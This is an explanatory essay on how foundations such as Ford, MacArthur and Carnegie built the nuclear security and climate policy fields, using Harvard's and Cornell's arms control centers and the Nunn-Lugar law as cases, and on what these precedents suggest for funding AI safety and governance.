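# How foundations built the nuclear security and climate fields, and what that suggests for AI

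## What foundations do when they build a field

Field-building is philanthropy that funds the people, institutions, journals and networks of a subject rather than a single project or result. American foundations have used it since the 1950s to produce experts on nuclear weapons who work outside government, and since the early 1990s to produce specialists and advocates on climate policy. Donors who worry about artificial intelligence are now building two young fields in much the same way. AI safety is technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. AI governance is research and policy work on the laws, standards and institutions that control AI. The nuclear and climate fields are these donors' closest precedents because they are old enough to have budgets, evaluations and some clear failures to study.

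The MacArthur Foundation's *What is Field Support?* describes its field-support grants as strengthening fields that are "essential to our effectiveness". A foundation builds a field because it expects the field to help achieve another goal, such as fewer warheads or lower emissions. The results are hard to judge mostly because the grants affect that goal indirectly, through the field.

### Who decides

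American tax law distinguishes private foundations from public charities. According to *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, from the IRS, the federal tax agency, a private foundation typically gets its money from a single major source, usually one family or company, and spends it mainly on grants to others. A public charity draws on many sources or is an institution such as a university or hospital. The universities and think tanks in the nuclear and climate cases are mostly public charities, and many of the centers inside them have relied on foundation money.

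A foundation must have a board of trustees, pay out at least five percent of its assets each year (its running costs count toward this) and file an annual tax form listing its grants. It does not have to put a member of the public on the board. The political philosopher Rob Reich pointed out in Boston Review in 2013 that the Gates Foundation's board then consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and the investor Warren Buffett.

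A foundation's trustees hold the legal power. The president runs the foundation and steers its choice of subjects, and program officers look for suitable organizations and work through proposals with them. These staff then recommend grants to the board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?*. How much the board decides depends on its workload. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has operated as the Andrew Carnegie Foundation since June 2026, had an endowment of $4.8 billion in September 2025 and a grant budget of $221 million for fiscal 2026, according to its *Media Center*. Its board approved 41 grants worth $47.94 million in June 2026, according to its *News & Stories* page. Trustees who approve 41 grants at once are unlikely to have debated many of them, so the program officer's judgment probably settles most cases. Where the donor is alive and interested,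 the donor can have the final say instead, and can redirect the whole budget by changing their mind.

Program officers usually justify a grant with a theory of change, the foundation's step-by-step account of how its grants will lead to the result it wants. Some foundations go further and practice strategic philanthropy, in which they plan backwards from a measurable goal and have experts choose the grants most likely to reach it.

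### Why private money pays for experts

Companies undersupply public goods, such as expert checks on a defense ministry's claims, because anyone can benefit from them without paying. Governments do pay for public goods, but Reich argues that elected politicians tend to fund the ones a majority wants, at about the level the voter in the middle would choose, and few voters ask for independent analysis of missile defense. A foundation has no voters or customers, so it can pay for public goods that only a minority wants. A foundation with a permanent endowment can also fund a twenty-year experiment, while firms have to show quarterly results and politicians face elections.

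In Reich's account, such an experiment succeeds when the state or the market takes it over, as happened with public libraries and the 911 emergency number. This standard fits field-building poorly because a government cannot take over the job of criticizing itself without undermining that criticism. The nuclear security field (the experts and organizations outside government who work on arms control, proliferation, nuclear materials and deterrence) may therefore need private money for as long as it is needed.

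Critics have long objected that foundations are unaccountable. Judge Richard Posner, whom Reich quotes, called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Taxpayers also bear part of the cost, and Reich gives an estimate of $53.7 billion in lost US revenue from charitable tax breaks in 2011. He concedes that foundations spread the preferences of the wealthy, but argues that a plutocratic check on official opinion may still be better than none. That is reasonable where many foundations disagree with one another, but a field with one or two large funders gets much less of that benefit. Its members also have less reason to speak up, since, as Reich notes, people who seek grants rarely criticize the people who make them.

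### The tools

A university center gives a subject a director, some rooms, a weekly seminar, and a reason for physicists and political scientists to read each other's work. Funders want it to produce a steady supply of research and teaching by people secure enough to disagree with officials. In the nuclear field, the model is the set of centers for arms control (agreed limits on weapons between states, rather than their abolition) that the Ford Foundation began funding in 1973.

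Fellowships pay a person, typically for a year or two, to learn the subject. The funder mainly hopes the fellow will build a career in the field, perhaps advising a senator or running an office in a ministry, and treats the fellow's papers as a side benefit.

An endowment is capital given to an institution so that the yearly income pays for an activity permanently. It is meant to end a center's dependence on its funder, but it is expensive. At a five percent payout, $1 million yields $50,000 a year, enough for a seminar series and perhaps a part-time administrator. A center that costs $1 million a year would need $20 million. An endowment also depends on the host university to honor the agreement after everyone who signed it has retired.

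Most grants are for a project, and the recipient must spend the money on the work it proposed. Core support is money that an organization may spend on anything it does, including rent. It lets a think tank drop its plans to work on a crisis that nobody foresaw when the grant began.

Regranters are organizations that collect money from several funders and decide which groups receive it. They let a donor with no staff rely on experts to choose grantees, and small groups can write one application where they might have written five. The risk is that a regranter becomes a bottleneck. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Liberation Ventures, which both raises money for the American reparations movement and works within it. The reviewers warned that it could become a gatekeeper and overshadow grassroots groups.

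Journals give new work somewhere to appear and a standard to meet. Convenings, which are meetings that a funder pays for and often chairs, are even cheaper and sometimes do more. A program director at Carnegie recalled a former president saying that the foundation had "more cachet than cash". Evaluators found that Carnegie's effort to build a field around parents' involvement in schools was very influential in bringing in other funders, although it had spent fairly little.

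Advocacy grants pay groups to press for a policy, and tax law makes core support somewhat more useful to these groups than project grants. The IRS taxes foundations on money they spend on lobbying or election campaigns, though it exempts nonpartisan analysis. A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies a little. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a core grant generally escapes the tax if the foundation has not earmarked it for influencing legislation, even if the charity later uses the money to lobby. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may give a project no more in any year than the project's budget for everything except lobbying. If a climate group plans a $500,000 project that includes $60,000 of lobbying, a foundation may give it up to $440,000.

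Most large donors don't give this way. *A New Role for Funders in Field Building Toward Social Change*, by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, puts field-building at 7 percent of US donors' gifts above $10 million.

### One way to judge a field

*The Strong Field Framework* (2009) is a widely used test of a field's strength. The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits and donors, produced it at the request of the James Irvine Foundation, a California funder. The framework defines a field as a community of organizations and individuals who work toward a common goal with a set of common approaches, and it divides a field's strength into five elements. The right-hand column below turns each element into a question about nuclear experts.

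| Element | What an assessor asks | The same question for nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Do people see themselves as members of one field, with a clear common purpose? | Do arms controllers and abolitionists think they are in the same business? |
| Standards of practice | Is there codified good practice, and training in it? | Do experts agree on how to verify a treaty, and does anyone teach it? |
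| Knowledge base | Is there credible evidence, and are there researchers and outlets to improve it? | Are there centers and journals that survive a dull decade? |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Are there influential leaders, and does a broad base stand behind them? | Who besides former officials would notice if the field vanished? |
| Funding and supporting policy | Is there enough money, and is the policy climate friendly? | How many funders are there, and do officials take the experts' calls? |

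Assessors fill this in mostly through interviews. They do 10 to 15 for a quick look and 25 to 50 for a thorough one, including some with critics of the field.

The framework has limits that matter for weapons and climate. Its worked example is early childhood education in Washington State, where people can write down good practice and train others in it. Advice on treaties is harder to codify. Bridgespan also tells assessors to define the field as narrowly as possible so they can see agreement among its members, which means the definition partly determines how much agreement they find. A field limited to supporters of arms control has a shared identity, but much of the agreement disappears once the field also includes people who want to abolish nuclear weapons and people who trust deterrence. Perhaps for this reason, Bridgespan lists six characteristics in its current version, which Nothmann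 and colleagues use, and asks for actors who are "heterogeneous yet complementary".

Bridgespan notes that not every field needs grassroots support, and gives the example of conflict resolution, which the Hewlett Foundation supported for two decades. Funders of arms control and climate law mostly assumed the same about their fields. They followed an insider strategy, which seeks policy change through experts, negotiation and elite coalitions rather than public mobilization. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, are more concerned about going without public support. They cite the effort to set standards for comparing medical treatments. Decades of work had won over the medical profession, but nobody had organized the public, and opponents recast the idea as "death panels".

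A field can also score well on all five elements without achieving its goals, because the framework measures the field's capacity rather than its effect on the world.

### Outputs, outcomes and attribution

Outputs are what a grant produces directly, such as people trained and papers published. Outcomes are the changes the funder wanted, which in nuclear security and climate were laws, treaties, fewer weapons and lower carbon dioxide emissions. Outputs can grow a lot while outcomes don't improve. From 2011 to 2023 the Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants, worth about $107 million, to build a field of early mathematics teaching. Nothmann and colleagues report that the number of papers on the subject in prominent early-childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 between 2018 and 2022. Fourth-grade math scores, which the foundation hoped eventually to raise, have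 stayed flat or fallen in recent years.

Those numbers don't show whether the program failed, because Covid closed schools partway through and scores might have fallen further without the grants. A field develops only once, so there is usually no comparison group to show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. The output figure has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the journals may have published more of everything. Fellowships are also hard to evaluate, since some fellows would have entered the field anyway.

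Delay makes it harder to judge which tactics work. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations says that change in hospice and palliative care took 20 years and the fight for marriage equality more than 40, far longer than a program officer stays in the job. Many causes also act at once. Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that came to a head in 2010, one for health insurance reform and one for cap-and-trade (a law that limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits to emit). Both had years of preparation, support from parts of business and a great deal of money. Congress passed the health law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". If so, a funder can learn little from either result about which tactics work.

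They advise funders to judge organizations over long periods by how well they adapt, instead of grading single grants, and to expect most of the bets in their portfolio to fail. Bridgespan's consultants advise funders to ask whether they contributed to a change rather than claim it as their own. Both ideas are sensible, but they make failure harder to detect. Almost any foundation that spends $100 million in a small field will have contributed something.

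The funder also tends to choose and pay the evaluator. Heising-Simons commissioned the evaluation of its own program, and the 79 percent of survey respondents who agreed that early math had become a higher research priority were its grantees. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which evaluated the foundation's last nuclear grants, scored progress against goals that MacArthur's own staff had written. Unfavorable findings in such evaluations deserve more weight than favorable ones, though the favorable ones may still be true.

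A field's fate after a funder leaves is rough evidence of how it would have developed without the funding. If the field shrinks, that suggests the money was sustaining part of it. But funders leave for reasons, such as the end of a war or a disappointing strategy, that can shrink a field on their own.

### The cases in order

Funding for university research on security in the United States has gone through four overlapping phases since the Second World War. First, wartime intelligence and then the CIA secretly funded research, mostly at Princeton and Yale, into the 1960s. In the 1970s and 1980s foundations openly and generously funded work on arms control. Most of them lost interest once the Cold War ended. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, money returned from the Pentagon, whose Minerva program, launched in 2008, funded social scientists, and from the foundations of the libertarian industrialists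 Charles and David Koch, which backed critics of American wars abroad. The second Trump administration has since ended Minerva and cut other federal money for universities, which may mark a fifth phase.

Fear of war explains these swings better than any evidence about what earlier grants had achieved, at least until 2024, when MacArthur closed its nuclear program while the risks were rising. The climate and AI cases overlap the later phases:

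- **1973:** Ford starts paying for university centers in arms control.
- **1984:** MacArthur begins its grants for international peace and security.
- **Early 1990s:** Carnegie pays for work on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, and a group of foundations sets up the Energy Foundation.
- **2001:** The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn found the Nuclear Threat Initiative.
- **2008:** ClimateWorks opens, with a plan to cut emissions by sector and region.
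- **2010:** The cap-and-trade bill dies in the Senate.
- **Mid-2010s:** Large donors begin to fund AI safety.
- **2024:** MacArthur, by then the largest foundation left in the nuclear field, makes its exit.

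## The Ford Foundation's university centers for arms control

The Ford Foundation had paid universities to produce foreign-policy experts for two decades before it set up centers on nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States had interests in regions that few Americans had studied, and the Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford foundations all paid to fill that gap. Rockefeller and Carnegie mainly funded university centers, such as those on Russia at Columbia and Harvard. Ford began with fellowships for students and established scholars, on which it spent $35 million over two and a half decades, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. Once there were enough experts to staff institutions, Ford funded those too. It gave $15 million in 1960 for the study of regions such as the Soviet Union and East Asia, and $21 million in 1961 to build programs at Indiana,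 Michigan, Yale and other universities.

Ford also made some early grants on weapons. It helped found the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and in the early 1960s it paid for an arms control study group of professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From 1963 it funded a committee that met Soviet scientists privately to discuss missile defenses and the spread of nuclear weapons. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, chaired the committee. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the committee's papers, Ford extended this grant several times, and it expired after a last meeting in Moscow in August 1975. Ford had been supporting Doty for ten years when it decided in 1973 to fund the center he founded at Harvard.

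### The 1973 appropriation

McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president from 1966 to 1979, knew Doty and knew how university centers get started. He had been Harvard's dean of arts and sciences before becoming national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *In Theory and In Practice* traces Harvard's first center for international affairs partly to a faculty group that Bundy assembled in 1956.

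The fullest account of what the two men did is an unpublished memorandum from 2000 by Steven Miller, a longtime member of the Harvard center. Miller worked from documents and people's recollections, and he warns that some of the recollections may be wrong. He writes that Bundy and Doty worried about where "the future arms control specialists, advocates, and policymakers" would come from once the generation that had worked out arms control after the war retired. According to local legend, they sketched the answer on a napkin, over a pitcher of martinis, at a summer arms control meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and Miller thinks the story might be true.

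They had some grounds for the worry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *New Directions in Arms Control* describes arms control thinking in the early 1970s as still based largely on a 1960 project, although weapons technology and relations with Moscow had changed a good deal. The Belfer Center's *Our History*, the Harvard center's own account, says that universities offered no courses on arms control and international security. That claim is probably too strong, since Cornell had opened an interdisciplinary Peace Studies Program in 1970.

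Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and in March 1973 Ford's trustees acted on its report by appropriating $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. The sum was small for Ford. Time reported that Bundy, in his first annual report, cut the foundation's grants to around $200 million a year, and $4.5 million is about 2 percent of that. Ford's 1973 annual report describes the purpose as training experts who could guide policy and replenishing the field's "intellectual capital".

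Ford's 1973 report lists first grants to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Harvard received $3 million, by Miller's account, and Cornell $400,000 over five years. If both grants came from the same appropriation, about $1.1 million remained for everyone else. Stanford also received a grant at about this time. Its *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers the year from March 1976, so if the reports were annual, the grant started in early 1974. That would explain why Ford's 1973 report leaves it out.

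Ford moved quickly because Bundy made the program a personal priority and, in Miller's words, "avoided the normal Foundation procedures and bureaucracy". Harvard professors with friends at Ford did not have to spend much time on proposals. The trustees still voted, and they had a consultants' report and a Ford Foundation staff paper, *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), which touched on the foundation's role in arms control. Bundy probably skipped the stage at which program officers solicit and compare proposals.

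Miller also writes that Ford acted "on its own initiative", but archival records make this less certain. Doty's committee kept a file on a lunch with "W. Bader" in October 1972, five months before the trustees voted. A conference list published by the Istituto Affari Internazionali (1969) places a William B. Bader in Ford's International Division. The file also contains a draft Ford budget, whose purpose is not clear from its label. Another folder holds a 1973 proposal to Ford for a "Center for Arms Control at Harvard". None of this settles who raised the idea first. Ford's president and its main grantee had been talking for years, so it may not make much sense to ask which of them took the initiative.

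This way of giving is fast and cheap, and it suits a subject with few qualified people. The drawback is that nobody finds out whether a university without such connections would have used the money better. It also tends to favor people the foundation's president already trusts. In the Kennedy White House, Bundy had opposed informal contacts with Soviet scientists when the maverick physicist Leo Szilard proposed them, but at Ford he renewed the grant for Doty's version of those contacts.

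The Cornell grant suggests that Bundy did not fund only people who agreed with him. The Cornell program's first research project was a study of civilian casualties from the American air war in Indochina. The researchers opposed the war, which Bundy had helped to expand. They published the study in 1972, and Ford made its $400,000 grant in 1973.

### What the money bought at Harvard

Harvard used its grant to open the Program for Science and International Affairs, with Doty as director. The program funded eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74, and by the next year it had a directing staff of four and 21 research fellows. This growth may be why the Harvard Gazette's *Paul Doty, 91, founder of Belfer Center* (2011) dates the founding to 1974, while most sources give 1973. Miller counts more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter century, or about 16 a year.

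In 1977 Ford gave another $4 million to turn the program into a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard's new Kennedy School of Government. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that it was one of the largest gifts in Harvard's history. He told another Crimson writer, Kendall, in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, that with a permanent endowment the program would no longer need "job shop" contract studies for the government or "soft" annual grants.

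Harvard had done contract research before. The Harvard Crimson reported that in the 1960s the university's older Center for International Affairs took money from the Defense Department for a study of an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and from the government's arms control agency for one on China and the Soviet Union. The center refused classified work and protected its right to publish, but the agencies were still paying for studies of their own policies. If Harvard had invested the whole $4 million, a five percent payout would have yielded $200,000 a year that no agency controlled.

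Graham Allison, the Kennedy School's incoming dean, thought the grant mattered mainly for the push it would give to at least six other research centers, most of which would have nothing to do with weapons. Ford wanted a permanent arms control center, and Allison's ambitious plan to build research centers probably did more to secure its future than the wording of the grant.

The center also published a quarterly journal, *International Security*, with Doty as editor-in-chief. In his introduction to the Stanford report, the biologist Joshua Lederberg discussed an article from the journal by the scholar Hedley Bull, who argued that bargains between the superpowers tend to preserve the existing distribution of power. So by early 1977 one group that Ford supported was already arguing with work that another had published, which is roughly what a funder hopes for when it builds a field.

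Lederberg was also frank with his funder about arms control itself. He wrote that the limits agreed in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the main US-Soviet negotiations of the decade, had at best sped up improvements in weapons technology and at worst set a minimum as well as a maximum for the two arsenals. One frank report does not show whether foundation money narrowed what other experts were willing to say.

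### How much of this was Ford's doing

The Harvard center's most prominent alumnus is Ashton Carter, a physicist who directed it from 1990 to 1993 and became secretary of defense in 2015. The center's history describes his appointment as proof of its influence on defense policy. It also counts more than 1,400 alumni by 2023, but that figure includes faculty, students and staff, so it isn't comparable to Miller's 400 fellows. Stanford's center is also associated with a defense secretary, William Perry. Cornell's center, which had no defense secretary, was better known for critics of the arms race such as the astronomer Carl Sagan.

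How much Ford contributed to these careers is uncertain. People who win fellowships at Harvard often do well in government anyway, and nobody appears to have tracked the applicants the center rejected, who would be the obvious comparison group. By the early 1990s, when its staff worked on the collapse of the Soviet Union, the center also had other funders. Its claims about that work have grown over time. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997* credits the center with a "material contribution" to the 1991 law that paid for securing Soviet weapons, while its current history calls the law "a direct result of our work". That history doesn't mention Ford, and it presents the founding as Doty's idea.

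Ford can also get too much credit. Carl Kaysen, an economist and government adviser who wrote Bundy's obituary for the American Philosophical Society, recalled that Stanford, Cornell and MIT created new centers with Ford's money. He was wrong about Cornell, where the chemist Franklin Long had founded the Peace Studies Program three years before the grant. Ford's money enlarged the program, which might have carried on at a smaller scale without it.

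The case for Ford's influence is strongest at Harvard in the first two years and weakens with each later decade. Harvard's program did not exist in 1972 but had 21 research fellows by 1974–75, and probably no one else would have paid for them that quickly.

### The Cornell endowment

Cornell's first grant was due to run out in 1978. Ford anticipated that universities might lose interest in the subject and offered a second grant to keep the Peace Studies Program going indefinitely. Its terms, which Ford set out in a letter of December 1978, were these:

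- Ford would give $500,000 and Cornell $250,000, making a fund of $750,000.
- The money would support research, publication, training and teaching until 1988, and after that the fund would be a permanent endowment for the same activities.
- Cornell would add an annual payment on top of the fund's income. It would be $30,000 in the first full year and would then rise "in accord with the total increase in the university's annual operating budget".

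At a five percent payout, the fund would yield $37,500 a year, less than half of the $80,000 a year that Ford's first grant had provided. Cornell's annual payment of $30,000 would bring the program's total to $67,500.

Cornell never made the payments, although its president, Frank Rhodes, had accepted Ford's terms and told Bundy that the university would also look for additional endowment. Five years later Judith Reppy, a scholar in the program, came across the commitment and prompted a Cornell vice president, Robert Barker, to draft a memorandum conceding that the university might be "delinquent". Nothing came of the memorandum, and members of the program raised the matter again without success, most recently in a 2016 letter. The university's center for international studies did give the program some office space and administrative help, but less of both over time.

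The clause on increases is ambiguous, because it describes them as a response to inflation but ties them to the university's budget, which has grown much faster than prices. If the payments had to rise only with inflation, the reading most favorable to Cornell, $30,000 in 1978 is worth nearly $150,000 in 2025. Forty-five years of payments at that rate come to more than $6 million in today's money. Ford's own $500,000 is worth about $2.5 million on the same conversion.

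Nobody enforced Cornell's promise, partly because the people who remembered its terms left Ford. Bundy left in 1979, within about a year of the letter, and the others left after him. Ford could have asked for its money back, but a foundation that is losing interest in a subject has little reason to fight a university over it. Cornell professors had the most to gain from a complaint, but they would have had to press their own employer. The annual payment was also easier to neglect than Cornell's $250,000 contribution to the fund, which was due once, at the start, when Ford was still paying attention. Administrators had to choose to make the annual payment every year, and by 1983 someone had to rediscover that it existed.

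Ford could have asked Cornell for its whole contribution as capital. At five percent, it takes $600,000 to produce $30,000 a year, so Cornell would have had to raise $850,000 instead of $250,000, and it might well have refused. The promise of future payments allowed the two sides to agree to a deal that neither was willing to fund in full.

The endowment still did some good. The weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported continues today, and the program survives as the Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies. The MacArthur Foundation also helped the program for some 25 years, so the endowment did not have to sustain it alone.

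### Ford turns to other subjects

By the early 1990s Ford had largely left the field it had helped create. The superpower arms race was over, and the foundation moved toward social justice and education in the United States. Kaysen connects this shift with Bundy's long concern about race relations. If he is right, Bundy helped set the direction that replaced the arms control program he had started.

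Ford kept some of its work on international security. The annual report of the Ford Foundation (1993) still has a chapter on international affairs, alongside others on governance, culture and reproductive health. A few years later Ford reorganized and folded that work into a program called Peace and Social Justice. In *Foundations In Security*, a survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Pasic found that Ford was still worried about nuclear weapons "loosely controlled by weak governments". But the largest peace and security grant he lists for Ford went to the United Nations, and the new program's four special initiatives were on the rights of women and minorities, development aid, local welfare policy, and relations between civic groups and governments.

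Other foundations were cutting back too. Pasic cites work by Mary Lord, an analyst of international grants, showing that funding for peace, security and international affairs fell while total foundation giving rose. He warns that the size of the decline depends on what counts as security, since many funders had begun to apply the word to environmental damage, migration and ethnic conflict.

The Harvard center, which Doty founded in 1973 to revive serious analysis of nuclear dangers and arms control, broadened in the same way. Joseph Nye, its director from 1984 to 1990, widened its definition of security to include social and economic matters, and in 1990 it added programs on the environment and on science policy. In 1997 Robert and Renée Belfer endowed it again, and it took their name. The center was then larger and more secure than ever, and international security was one of its four research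 programs.

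## The Carnegie Corporation and the securing of Soviet weapons

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, Congress passed a law to help secure and dismantle them. The law, known as Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, was the best-known policy effect of the Harvard center that Ford had founded. By then Ford had largely left the field, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York was paying for the research. People cite Nunn-Lugar more than any other case as proof that philanthropy can change nuclear policy, and they usually credit Carnegie.

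### Hamburg's program

The Carnegie Corporation, now called the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, made grants on nuclear weapons after the Second World War and through the 1960s, then stopped, according to its own history. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who became president in 1982, revived the work in 1983 with a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. He had helped organize a 1978 meeting of American, Soviet and West European scholars on preventing crises. Hamburg later recalled that the subject "was strange to everybody" at the foundation, and that some people doubted whether it should pay universities for work that might contradict the government.

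The program paid for research on arms control and Soviet relations, and its best-known project linked three teams. Ashton Carter's group at Harvard studied the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and William Perry's at Stanford studied the Soviet arms industry. John Steinbruner led the third, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that also had a $5 million grant from MacArthur. The teams worked on what they called cooperative security, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would open their arsenals to each other and reduce and guard them together.

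Carnegie also funded study groups of American and Soviet scholars, which met once a year in each country. Carnegie and MacArthur supported week-long seminars at which the Aspen Institute brought members of Congress together with specialists. Carnegie and the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation paid for a series of dinners in Washington. Hamburg told the politicians that these meetings were for learning facts they might need in ten years, not for arguing about current bills. Nunn and Lugar eventually joined Hamburg, Perry and Steinbruner on a steering committee on the spread of weapons.

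Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) adds that in the early 1990s the foundation asked McGeorge Bundy, who had set up Ford's arms control centers, to help chair a committee on reducing the nuclear danger. A task force on proliferation followed, and its 1991 report was the Harvard study Carter presented to the senators.

### From the coup to the vote

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, collects the participants' accounts of what happened next. The accounts agree on the main events.

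In August 1991 Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help Moscow keep control of its weapons. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. The two men merged their plans into one amendment to the defense bill, which covered aid, the safe storage and destruction of weapons, the conversion of arms factories, and housing for retired missile officers. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on November 13.

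Carter had meanwhile written *Soviet Nuclear Fission* with Steven Miller and two other co-authors. They argued that a system for guarding nuclear weapons depends on the society around it, so a revolution could break the system, and they recommended an American assistance program.

On November 19 Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to a meeting with Nunn and Lugar. Carter briefed the senators on the study, then stayed behind with three of their aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators, and the day after that Nunn and Lugar argued for the bill in the Washington Post. The Senate approved it 86 to 8 on November 25. (Carter and Perry's memoir gives the date as November 28, which was Thanksgiving.) The Senate's version allowed $500 million from the Pentagon's budget, but the law President George H. W. Bush signed on December 12 provided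 $400 million.

In March 1992, after the vote, Carnegie subsidized a trip to Russia and Ukraine for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators, with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Afterwards Congress added factory conversion, environmental cleanup and officers' housing to the program, all of which had been in the failed amendment.

Two of the grantees went on to run the policy they had proposed. In 1993 Carter became an assistant secretary of defense, responsible for the program, and in 1994 Perry became secretary of defense. Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard study, joined the Pentagon in 1993 to help carry out the program.

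### What the program removed

The government called the program Cooperative Threat Reduction. Lugar published running totals, and Soskis gives these for December 2009:

| Removed or destroyed | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 768 |
| Sites for those missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
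| Chemical weapons | 960 metric tons |

The warheads were a little over a quarter of the 1991 arsenal. The Lugar Center put the warhead total at more than 7,600 in 2016, so nearly all of that work was finished by 2009, while the total for chemical agents had risen above 4,000 tons. By then the program had also expanded to biological weapons and to countries outside the former Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

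The program also bought or removed dangerous material in single operations. In 1994 it flew 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20 to 30 weapons by Carnegie's estimate, out of Kazakhstan. An American diplomat, Andy Weber, had heard about the uranium from local contacts and spent months winning the trust of the director of the factory that held it, partly on a hunting trip.

Newman (2001), in *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, judges the program central to the return of every strategic nuclear weapon from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by the end of 1996. This was arguably the program's largest achievement, since it left one nuclear state where there might have been four. The return of the weapons has become more controversial since Russia invaded Ukraine, and Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine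 to give them up. But Ukraine lacked the money to maintain them, and most of its politicians wanted them gone.

The totals overstate what the money achieved, because Russia had agreed to cut its arsenal anyway. Newman claims that the Russian part of the program made the cuts happen sooner than Russia could have managed alone. The program also started slowly. In the program's early years, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that it had done "relatively little" and had become another Pentagon bureaucracy.

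### Testing Carnegie's claim

Carnegie's 2012 account says that the Harvard report "led to the development" of the law. Nunn came close to agreeing in a speech that the Clinton White House published, saying that the report had "an astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus within three or four weeks of hearing it.

Several of the accounts that Soskis reviewed conclude that Carter's briefing made the difference, because the amendment failed before it and Congress accepted the idea afterwards. But too much else changed in those twelve days for the comparison to show much. The bill gained a respected Republican sponsor and lost some of its least popular parts, and Nunn and Lugar attached it to a different bill. Soviet officials were also in Washington making the same case. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, had told senators in October that his country could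 not afford to store and dismantle its weapons safely, and he visited Lugar at about the time of Carter's briefing. Some of the support had little to do with anyone's analysis. Carter and Perry admit that not all of it was "motivated strictly by the problem at hand", and Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the vote-trading at the breakfast.

Other participants and scholars give Carnegie less credit:

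- Richard Combs, a Nunn aide who helped draft the law, wrote that the Harvard study reinforced a conviction Nunn already held.
- Carter and Perry say that the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan when they met.
- An official who had worked at the Harvard center said that Nunn's interest sped up the center's research, so some of the influence ran from the senator to the scholars.
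- Lugar suggested in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.
- Newman argues that Congress was decisive in formulating and shaping the program.
- Budjeryn (2017), in *Sen. Sam Nunn*, credits Nunn with a key role in conceiving the legislation.

Newman studied Congress and found that it mattered most, while Sara Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 dissertation Soskis quotes at length, studied expert communities and found that experts persuaded Congress. Many of the most favorable witnesses also have a stake in the story. As secretary of defense, Carter presided over a 2016 ceremony that gave an award to Jane Wales, the Carnegie program officer who had made his grant. Lugar's remark deserves some extra weight because it credits people outside his own circle.

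Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". This seems right, so the report's importance depends on how much a delay would have mattered. Congress was days from its winter recess, and by the time it returned the Soviet Union no longer existed. But if critics could still complain years later that few projects had started, a law passed in the spring of 1992 might have reached the same missiles at about the same time. The early offer of money probably mattered most for bargaining with the new governments, which had to decide quickly what to do with the weapons they had just inherited.

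Carnegie probably saved some months, improved the program's design, and supplied people who could run it. Kutchesfahani's interviewees stress Hamburg's personal relationships, and one called him the "principal instigator" of the November meeting. Nunn and Lugar could have found a Harvard physicist without a foundation's help, but they might not have trusted him enough to let him draft a bill the same day. The collapse of the Soviet Union created the demand for the program, and two senators with standing in their parties won the votes for it. Carnegie's money could not have produced the demand or the votes, though it may have helped Nunn get to Moscow if the Budapest conference was one of the Aspen meetings that Carnegie supported.

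The total that Carnegie and MacArthur spent on the field in the 1980s and 1990s is unknown. Soskis left it as a question for later research, and without that figure nobody can calculate the return on the grants.

### Having a policy ready for a crisis

The general idea behind the case is that politicians in a crisis want a policy sooner than anyone can develop one. A foundation can pay experts to do the work beforehand, even though nobody in power has asked for it. Hamburg compared foundations to venture capital, and said he often told the groups he supported that he did not know "when, if ever" anyone would use their work.

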